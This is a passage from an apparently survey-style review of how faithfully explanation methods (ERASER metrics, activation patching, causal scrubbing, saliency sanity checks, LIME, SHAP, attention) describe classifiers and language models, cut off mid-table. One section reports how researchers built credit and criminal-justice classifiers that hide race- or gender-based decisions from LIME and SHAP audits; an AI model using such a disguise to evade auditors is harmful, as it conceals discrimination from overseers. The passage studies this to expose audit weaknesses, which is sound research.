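| moving, superb | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| film, with | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

"Superb" alone is enough for a confident prediction, so it scores well on sufficiency. But removing it barely changes the prediction, because the model can still use "moving". Selecting both words scores well on both measures. The negative score means the model became slightly more confident once the other words were gone.

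SHAP and LIME score every word but don't choose which words make up the explanation, so researchers have to set a cutoff. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results, adapting the AOPC measure from image research. They also reported results for random scores as a comparison. Attention weights usually agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked, but LIME's selections were more comprehensive on all seven datasets. A researcher who measured only agreement with people would often have preferred the less faithful method.

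DeYoung and colleagues described how to measure faithfulness as an open question, which was partly why they released the test data publicly. They also exempted models in which one component picks out a passage and another makes the prediction from that passage alone, which they considered faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that models with built-in explanations should meet the same standard as everything else.

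In the ERASER paper, DeYoung and colleagues cite several studies from 2016 to 2019 that had already erased or altered the supposedly important words or pixels and measured the effect. They describe this as the usual way to evaluate faithfulness automatically. Some earlier work therefore did require causal faithfulness, at least for inputs.

### Interventions inside language models before ChatGPT

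Researchers were also intervening on the insides of language models before ChatGPT. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 using causal mediation analysis, a method from the social sciences for tracing how a cause produces its effect. After the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 tends to give "she" a higher probability than "he" as the next word. Changing "nurse" to "man" reverses this, and Vig and colleagues wanted to know which of the model's components carried the effect.

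They ran the model on the "man" version and recorded the activity of one component, such as a neuron. They then ran it on the "nurse" version with that component set to the recorded value. If the preference for "she" shrank, part of the effect of changing the word passed through the component, which they called the indirect effect. To find the direct effect, they changed the word while holding the component at its original value.

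Yanai Elazar and colleagues, including Jacovi and Goldberg, published amnesic probing in 2021. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. To test whether it did, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe, erased the direction in the model's activity that the probe relied on, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property. Then they measured how much worse the language model BERT became at predicting missing words.

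Researchers compared the damage from erasing the information a probe had detected with the damage from erasing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model needed that information. Language researchers were therefore already rejecting correlational evidence about a model's internals, and using random controls, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

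### What researchers reported in practice

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) checked how often researchers tested their explanation methods. They searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words related to "explain" and "interpret", and found 606 papers. After removing workshop papers, tutorials and papers on other subjects, they had 361, of which 312 introduced an explanation method. They read the main text of each of these 312 and recorded how its authors had evaluated the method.

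A third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable and that the authors may have picked for that reason. Some quantitative evaluation was included in 58% of the papers, and a study with human participants in 22%. Fewer than a quarter of those studies used experts in the field the explanation was designed for.

Even the 58% overstates how often researchers tested faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, including correctness (faithfulness to the model) and coherence (agreement with what people already believe). Most papers with a quantitative evaluation measured only one or two of the twelve, and more measured coherence than correctness. In the wider set of 361 papers, Nauta and colleagues list about 60 that compared explanations with an expected answer drawn from human knowledge,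 and about 30 that removed or added features in order of importance, as in pixel-flipping.

The division makes faithfulness tests look slightly rarer than they were, because Nauta and colleagues put checks much like ERASER's sufficiency under a different property, output-completeness, which also includes tests that involve no intervention. The choice of conferences probably makes faithfulness tests look more common, since papers at less selective venues may have had weaker evaluations. The search also missed relevant work, such as the pixel-flipping paper by Samek and colleagues, which did not appear at any of the twelve conferences and has neither search word in its title.

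Evaluation practice improved over the period, as the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly. The share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Nauta and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017, of which only 21% had any evaluation beyond toy examples.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, asked how often researchers test explanations on people. They worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI, then searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user interview" and "human evaluation". This left 253 papers, 16 of them off topic. Three people with a background in explainable AI scored each of the other 237 and found that 128 had tested the explanation on people. That is just over half of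 the 253 papers and 0.7% of all the papers collected.

The 0.7% is probably much too low. A paper that described a user study but didn't mention it in the abstract would count as having none. Nauta and colleagues read full papers and found user studies in 22%, though their sample was much more selective. Suh and colleagues noted that even if their figure were too low by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. Many of the studies they found were weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

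A user study can't establish faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg showed with their misleading highlights. But these counts rule out the defence that the older research had chosen a different standard and aimed to help people instead of describing the model. Suh and colleagues call tests with people the gold standard, and Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to keep people out of the evaluation, but a large part of the field met neither standard.

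This record also weakens comparisons between old and new explanations. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that methods such as integrated gradients generally explained older models more faithfully than language models. They attribute this to the older models' simpler structure but cite no measurement, and they acknowledge that explanations of older models often looked plausible without being faithful. If a third of the papers that introduced explanation methods offered only examples, the reputation of those methods on older models is poor evidence that they worked.

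### What mechanistic interpretability added

Mechanistic researchers built a stricter set of tests from interventions on a model's internals. The basic test is activation patching, which replaces a component's activity in one run of the model with its activity from another. It measures essentially the same indirect effect that Vig and colleagues measured.

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good language model continues with "Mary". To measure one component's effect on this answer, a researcher first measures how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John". The researcher then runs the model on the same sentence with unrelated names and records the component's activity. Finally, the researcher reruns the original prompt, replacing the component's activity with the recorded activity. If the gap between the two scores falls from 4 points to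 1, the component's effect is 3 points.

Researchers can also set the component to zero or to its average value, and the choice can change the result, as the choice between blurring and a constant colour did for pixels. Patching every connection in a large model takes a lot of computation, so some methods estimate the effects from gradients. One of them, edge attribution patching, scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass. It closely resembles gradient saliency, applied to internal connections instead of pixels, so its scores also need checking against real interventions.

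Activation patching shows that a component matters, but not what it represents. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions, which test hypotheses about what a component represents. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that one group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 6 + 1 + 5, then copies those neurons' activity from the second run into the first. The neurons should now hold 7 instead of 5, so the network should answer 11 (7 + 4) instead of 9. If it does, the hypothesis has correctly predicted an answer that neither original sum would give.

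Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether details that are irrelevant under a hypothesis can be changed without hurting the network's performance. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that certain neurons hold only the sum of the first two. Replacing those neurons' activity on 2 + 3 + 4 with their activity on 1 + 4 + 8 should then leave the answer at 9, because the first two numbers add up to 5 in both. The researcher makes similar random swaps throughout the network, wherever they should make no difference under the hypothesis. If performance drops, the hypothesis has left out something the network uses.

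Kevin Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for a circuit in 2022, when they studied how a small version of GPT-2 handles sentences like the one about Mary and John:

- Faithfulness, in this narrower sense, means that the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness means that this stays true after the researcher removes any group of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the model.
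- Minimality means that every component makes a large difference at least once, if necessary after the removal of others.

An invented example shows why completeness matters. A model scores 4 on a task, and its component A alone also scores 4, so a circuit consisting only of A is faithful. But removing A from the full model lowers the score only to 3.5, because component B takes over, while removing A from the circuit lowers the score to 0. The circuit is incomplete because it omits B, which lets the model do the task without A.

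Adding B solves the problem. B also satisfies minimality, because removing it once A is gone lowers the score from 3.5 to 0, even though removing it while A is working makes no difference. A component that made no difference in any combination would violate minimality. Wang and colleagues found backup components like B in GPT-2.

Faithfulness of a circuit closely resembles sufficiency in ERASER, with components in place of words. Comprehensiveness would also have revealed the missing backup, as it revealed the missing "moving" in the film review. But comprehensiveness tests only one removal, while Wang and colleagues required a test for every possible group of components in the circuit. A circuit of 20 components has over a million such groups, so in practice researchers can test only some of them.

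### The standard in November 2026

In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues propose a unified framework for evaluating mechanistic claims on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They argue that a strong method should do well on all five, and that researchers should report all five, not only the favourable ones.

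Attribution faithfulness compares the importance a method assigns to a component with the measured effect of intervening on it. Metrics include the correlation between the two and the average size of their difference. In the loan example, SHAP gave debt 15 points, but changing debt alone moved the prediction by 10, so the error was 5 points. This applies an old idea in a new setting, as LIME has minimised a similar error since 2016.

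Causal validity asks whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the component ÷ normal performance

specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ total effect on all behaviours tested

Suppose a model normally scores 4, scores 1 without a circuit, and scores 3.2 with only the circuit. Necessity is then 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, and sufficiency is 3.2 ÷ 4, or 0.8. Both measures have direct predecessors in ERASER, but a high sufficiency is good here, unlike in ERASER. If removing the circuit lowers the target score by 3 points and the scores on two unrelated tasks by half a point each, specificity is 3 ÷ (3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. Specificity matters more for a general-purpose language model than for a single-purpose classifier, because a component that matters to every task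 explains little about any one of them.

Stability means that the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the prompt. Critics were already demanding this of LIME in 2018. But SAEs need an additional check, because retraining one from a different random starting point may produce different features. Human interpretability is measured partly by how much better people predict the model's behaviour with the explanation than without it. Ribeiro and colleagues had already included some tests on people in the LIME paper.

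The new demands are greatest for completeness. Barez and colleagues ask how much of the behaviour the identified components account for, over what share of inputs they matter, and how much internal activity the explanation leaves out. Nauta and colleagues had included a similar property in their review, how much of the model's internal workings an explanation covers, but found that researchers often assessed it only qualitatively. SHAP and LIME don't describe internal workings, so they can't meet this demand on any model. But if SHAP fails a deletion test on a chatbot, it has failed a kind of test that researchers were already using in 2015.

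The framework also makes some good habits expected practice. Samek and colleagues compared heatmaps with random orderings, and Barez and colleagues want researchers to compare every circuit with random sets of components of the same size. They also ask for several random seeds and an account of where the explanation fails. Benchmarks now enforce part of this by scoring many methods on the same causal tests. One benchmark, MIB, measures how well methods find the components that matter to a behaviour.

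But the framework itself is voluntary. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any pass mark may be arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions could require too many resources for large studies. They also complain that mechanistic papers often present carefully selected examples, omit simple baselines and focus more on whether an explanation is understandable than on whether it is faithful. Nauta and colleagues made much the same complaints about explainable AI four years earlier.

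## Strict tests applied to the classifiers that came before generative models

Between 2018 and 2022, several research groups put explanation methods through tests that a good-looking heatmap could fail. They used image, text and credit classifiers, the kinds of model researchers had designed the methods for, so generative AI can't have caused the failures. Some popular methods produced nearly the same explanations after researchers destroyed the model, or ranked pixels no better than chance. Other methods passed, and some of the tests turned out to be flawed.

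### Scrambling the network's weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers should therefore change a map of what the network relies on. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They randomised Inception v3's weights in 17 stages, from the output layer back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals.

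Plain gradients passed because their maps changed substantially. GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from gradients in one of the network's last layers, also passed. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when no trained weights were left. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model.

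The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the pixel values. This multiplication copies the picture into the map, so a bird in one photograph was still visible after several stages of randomisation. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random.

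Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could also mistake the integrated-gradients maps for legitimate ones.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had confounded the test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit. Correct maps of the trained and untrained networks would then look alike. They instead put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of categories. In their example maps, both guided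 backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one. So guided backpropagation depends on the model, at least on tasks like this. They still accept that a map should depend on the model, but think the test may be too easy to help anyone choose between methods.

A method can also pass for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined one of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used. It compares two maps patch by patch, and part of it is

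(2 × covariance + *C*) ÷ (variance of map A + variance of map B + *C*)

where *C* is a constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and *C* is 0.01. Two identical patches have a covariance of 1 and score 1. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of 0 and score about 0.005, which counts as an excellent result because the map has changed completely. A method that drew random dots would therefore pass. Gradients in networks of this kind are noisy, so their good score may partly reflect the noise.

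Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, and a correct map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. It doesn't fully answer the criticism of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed almost the same after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer.

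Binder and colleagues used a test closer to pixel-flipping, in which they replaced patches of the image with blurred copies. On this test, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. A researcher who used only this test would have recommended a method that fails the randomisation test.

### Removing pixels and retraining the network

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) had already criticised tests that delete pixels and measure how far the network's score falls. An image with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

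Their solution was to remove the pixels and retrain. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, ranked the pixels of every image with each explanation method, and replaced the top-ranked ones with the average colour. For each condition, they then trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy on altered test images. If the method found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly. They tested 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels.

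These are the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy means a better explanation.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Plain gradients | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

With no pixels removed, accuracy was 76.68%. The three popular methods in the middle of the table did worse than both a random ranking and an edge detector. The pattern was similar on photographs of birds and food, although guided backpropagation did slightly better than a random ranking when only 10% of the pixels were removed.

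The two methods at the bottom of the table did far better. Both compute gradients on 15 noisy copies of the image. Squared SmoothGrad averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients themselves, was no better than chance. Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain the difference but noticed that the successful methods tended to remove whole objects.

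The experiment also shows how misleading the older test could be. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining but only to 63.53% with it. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unlike those the model was trained on.

However, a test that retrains the network no longer examines the original one. Suppose a bank's model relies entirely on an applicant's total debt, and monthly repayments closely track debt. An explanation that ranks debt first is correct. But if a tester removes debt and retrains, the new model can use repayments instead, so its accuracy barely falls and the correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem and measured accuracy at several levels of removal, hoping to see a sharp drop once the last redundant input was gone.

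Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the test also favours blurry maps. They processed finished maps without using the model or the data. This could not add information about the model, but it often improved the scores. An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), reports similar evidence from a retraining test on small photographs. Networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, were gone. GradCAM did much better, but smoothing another method's map brought that method up to GradCAM's level.

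A bias in the test towards blurry maps may explain part of VarGrad's success. It may also have penalised plain gradients, which scatter their scores across the image, because a retrained network can often guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours. But a random ranking scatters the missing pixels too, so this doesn't obviously explain why plain gradients did worse than a random ranking.

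### Classifiers built to deceive LIME and SHAP

One reason to run LIME or SHAP on a credit model is to check whether it discriminates. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that would pass such a check while deciding by race or gender alone. Their data covered 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants.

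LIME and SHAP found the bias in classifiers that were not designed to hide it. The disguised classifiers exploited the altered copies that both methods make of each input, which often look unlike any real record. LIME then ranked a harmless feature first for every test case about defendants and communities, and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP ranked something other than race or gender first for 84% of the defendants, all the communities and 85% of the loan applicants.

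SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the disguise relied on two harmless features instead of one, it worked on SHAP for only 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities. Fooling SHAP also required making the classifiers less biased, and they agreed with the openly biased versions in 75% to 91% of cases. Researchers are still working on defences, such as the one proposed in *SHLIME* (2025).

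These percentages show that a LIME or SHAP report with no sign of bias can't prove a model is fair when its developer has a reason to hide something, which could matter to a bank that buys its model from an outside company. They are not error rates for ordinary use, since most banks presumably don't design their models to deceive an auditor.

### Different explanations of the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods contradict each other on ordinary models. They also interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. Almost all of them thought it made no sense to compare the raw scores of different methods. They wanted methods to agree on which features mattered most, in what order and in which direction.

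Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. Suppose one method lists an applicant's top three features as debt, income and age, while another lists debt, age and occupation. The lists share two of their three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only debt is in the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on several kinds of classifier. On a model that sorted news sentences by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But when integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, their correlation was 0.001, or practically none.

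As the loan example showed, disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. But a lender who has to state the main reasons for a refusal needs to choose between them, and the data scientists had no good way to do that. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree more. This would spare the lender the choice, but the methods could still all be wrong.

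Krishna and colleagues also found evidence that the methods do worse on more complicated models. Disagreement was similar or stronger on neural networks than on logistic regression, a much simpler model. It was also stronger on credit data with 20 features than on criminal records with seven, and stronger again on text. The datasets differ in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of input size. Still, if the trend continues, disagreement should be worse on a long chatbot prompt.

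### The dispute over attention

Language researchers had a similar argument about attention weights, which many papers presented as showing which words a model relied on. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this claim mainly on BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital notes, and answering questions about news articles.

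Jain and Wallace argued that if attention were a faithful explanation, it should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the prediction. Neither was consistently true for the BiLSTMs. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Simpler models that processed each word separately had correlations of 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTMs did worse because their representation of each word includes information from the whole text, so attention to a word such as "waste" isn't attention to that word alone.

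Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model as it was. In one negative film review, the model paid most attention to "waste", but they found a different set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction. They concluded that nobody could say the model had called the review negative because of "waste". Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. The diabetes task was an exception, because moving attention away from a few telling words did change the diagnosis. They also acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth, and that a prediction might have several plausible explanations.

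Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied a few months later in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that a second explanation did not make the first one false.

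Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. When they forced a news classifier to give every word equal weight, its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the news datasets for this reason.

Then they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while giving high attention weights to different words. This worked, though the attention patterns were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had inserted. To find out whether the new patterns were as good as the old, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that processed words one at a time. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. So only the original weights favoured useful words.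 One of the four datasets, on types of anaemia, showed no such difference.

But the simple network is a different model, so its score shows that the words were useful for the task, not that the original model relied on them. Retraining after removing pixels has the same limitation. Wiegreffe and Pinter said that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether someone wants plausibility or faithfulness, and that the imitators should worry anyone looking for the one true account of a model's decision. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concluded that researchers who want faithful word scores should use saliency methods, which exist for that purpose. By then, Adebayo, Hooker and their colleagues had found serious faults in several of those methods on images.

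### Newer classifiers

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) re-tested six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data with no pattern to find. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and assigned the labels at random. They then trained the text classifiers BERT and the more recent ModernBERT on these sequences, ten times each, and recorded which token each method ranked first.

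Because there was no real pattern to find, the top-ranked token should have been spread evenly over the positions and symbols. Instead, every method favoured some positions or symbols more than chance could explain. For ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. Some of this may come from biases the classifiers kept from their earlier training on ordinary text. But the methods favoured different things on the same classifier, so at least some of them added their own bias. A model with less bias towards positions tended to have more towards particular symbols, so the newer classifier wasn't simply better.

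*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and found apparent signs of social emotion. It reports a similar result for a BERT network that had random weights and had learned nothing. A probe trained on the network's internal activity could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. The paper treats this as the same kind of failure that Adebayo and colleagues found, and lists similar failures of newer techniques, including sparse autoencoders. It recommends repeating every analysis on a randomised network and comparing the results.

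### Credit models and chatbots

Several well-known saliency methods were already doing badly in 2018, before generative models arrived, on the photographs and networks for which researchers had designed them. They did worse than a random ranking across three large collections of photographs, so they did not fail only because the standard was unreasonably high. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about critics who reject a method because of a single counterexample, but these failures were much broader.

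Most of the harshest results concern gradient methods on images. There is less evidence about LIME and SHAP on credit models, which matter more to bank supervisors. Slack and colleagues found that both methods identified the bias when nobody had hidden it, but the model used a single feature, which made it about as easy to explain as a model can be. SHAP may well have been good enough for many credit models, but none of these experiments measured how well its scores for an ordinary credit model predict the effect of changing an applicant's details.

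These results don't measure how large the drop is on generative models either. They belong in the older model's row of the two-by-two comparison, where they show that methods failed strict tests. A method that did badly on classifiers could do just as badly on a chatbot or much worse, and the trend Krishna and colleagues found gives some reason to expect worse.

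## One test applied to small classifiers and to large language models

The studies that come closest to keeping the test the same while switching to larger, newer models don't show a steady fall in scores, and changing the test often affects scores more than changing the model does. But it is hard to give two models the same test, because the scores partly depend on how each model reacts to damaged text.

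### LIME on four sizes of one classifier

In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024), Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues ran LIME on four versions of the text classifier DeBERTaV3, with 22 million to 304 million parameters. In two of their three datasets, MNLI and e-SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The third, CoS-e, contains commonsense questions with five possible answers each.

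They took 100 examples from each dataset and measured comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's probability when they removed the top-scoring words. They averaged the falls from removing the top 10%, 30% and 50% of words. On the two datasets where people had marked the important words, they also measured overlap, the number of words that both LIME and people selected divided by the number that either selected.

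| DeBERTaV3 version | Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness, CoS-e | Overlap with people, e-SNLI | Overlap with people, CoS-e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.726 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.233 |
| Small | 0.724 | 0.316 | 0.259 | 0.231 |
| Base | 0.764 | 0.356 | 0.254 | 0.235 |
| Large | 0.778 | 0.391 | 0.256 | 0.230 |

Comprehensiveness was highest on the largest model for all three datasets. The standard errors are around 0.02, so only the rise on CoS-e is clearly bigger than chance variation. None of these results suggests that LIME got worse as the model grew.

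Heyen and colleagues nevertheless suspect that LIME's explanations reflect what a model does less accurately as models get larger, because accuracy improved with size while agreement with people did not. This doesn't follow, because a larger model could get more answers right by relying on words that people ignore, and a faithful explanation would then disagree with people. On e-SNLI, accuracy also rose only from 92.0% to 93.2%, so there was little improvement to explain.

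Heyen and colleagues acknowledge that their suspicion seems to contradict their comprehensiveness results, and they have doubts about comprehensiveness too. If two sentences are unrelated, removing words usually leaves them unrelated, so even a correct explanation gets a low score.

DeBERTa is also small, and it only classifies. In 2024, Wei Zhou and colleagues made a closer comparison, between RoBERTa-large, a classifier with 355 million parameters, and Vicuna, a generative model with 13 billion. Kamp and colleagues report that Zhou's team found no clear effect of size on faithfulness, and that the results depended strongly on the dataset and the attribution method.

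### Why equal scores can mean different things

A perfect explanation can get different scores on different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two toy models that each add up four features and output 1 when all four are present. In the first model the features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the second they contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Suppose an attribution method reports these contributions exactly, and a tester removes the features in order of importance:

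- The first model's output falls by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75.
- The second model's output falls by 0.7, then 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90.

The second model gets the better score only because it relies mostly on one feature. Redundancy also lowers the best possible score, because if a model needs only one of two features, removing the first does nothing.

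Edin and colleagues correct for this by searching for the removal orders that give the highest and lowest possible scores on each model and input:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both toy explanations then score 1. An exact search tries every order, which takes a lot of computation, and even the faster approximation took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on BERT.

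Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve classifiers built from BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect on the first and poor on the second. Normalising the scores often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of methods on a single model. They found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared models without normalising. Heyen and colleagues didn't normalise either, so their rising scores on CoS-e may mean only that the larger models relied on fewer words or started out more confident.

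Some differences remained after the correction. On longer Yelp reviews, the best method scored 0.75 on a BERT classifier and 0.44 on a RoBERTa classifier, both trained on film reviews. So attribution methods can work much worse on one model than on another, even when both are classifiers from before ChatGPT.

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, also found a large gap between models with almost the same accuracy. They masked words in order of importance until the classifier changed its answer, and gave a higher score when fewer words were needed. On a dataset of toxic comments, BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8, although their F1 scores were 90.3 and 90.7. RoBERTa never changed its answer on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

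But about 91% of the comments in that dataset were inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment hardly ever makes it toxic. RoBERTa's low score may therefore show that it reasonably kept classifying these comments as inoffensive. Crothers and colleagues conclude that researchers can use masking scores to compare explanations of one model, but not to compare the interpretability of different models. They suggest calling the measure "sensitivity to iterative masking".

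### Text with the words missing

The tests also depend on how a model handles out-of-distribution input, meaning text unlike anything it saw in training. Hooker and colleagues had raised this problem for photographs with missing pixels. For text, Crothers and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on ordinary and masked sentences. In film-review sentences averaging 12 tokens, masking two important tokens moved the activity far from what ordinary sentences produce.

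In one of their examples, a classifier is 99.1% confident that a phrase about "beautiful images and solemn words" is positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers this to 71.7%, but masking the remaining words around them raises it back to 94.8%. The explanation had found the words that mattered, but would get the lowest possible score on a test that measures when the classifier changes its answer.

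This complicates any comparison between BERT and a chatbot. BERT was trained to fill in masked words, so its training inputs at least included masks. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues had to use its end-of-text marker instead. Tests with the same name can therefore do quite different things to the two models.

One solution is to train models on text with missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained on partly masked text, so a test that masks words gives it the kind of input it was trained on. This helps only with models trained or retrained in this way, and most language models in use write from left to right without masks.

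### Fifty random sets of words

Another solution is to damage the same text in the same way but at random, and see whether the explanation does any better. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a test on this idea. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, remove or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

score = (probability with the selected tokens − probability with empty text) ÷ (original probability − probability with empty text)

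In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and empty text 0.50. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive", which get 0.72 on their own. The score is (0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. They repeat the calculation with 50 random token sets of the same size. If the explanation scores higher than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

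Basu and Chakraborty also try replacing the unselected words instead of deleting them. The replacements come from other texts in the dataset and exclude words that would give away the answer. The sentence might become "gorgeous a seductive an", with a probability of 0.61. The score falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. They call the deletion result faithful and the replacement result weakly faithful, although both would count as faithful under their cutoff of 60%.

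They applied the test to seven language models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The four tasks were judging short film-review sentences (SST-2), judging full film reviews (IMDB), comparing pairs of sentences (e-SNLI) and sorting news by topic (AG News). These are the win rates for attention, with deletion first and replacement second:

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
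| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
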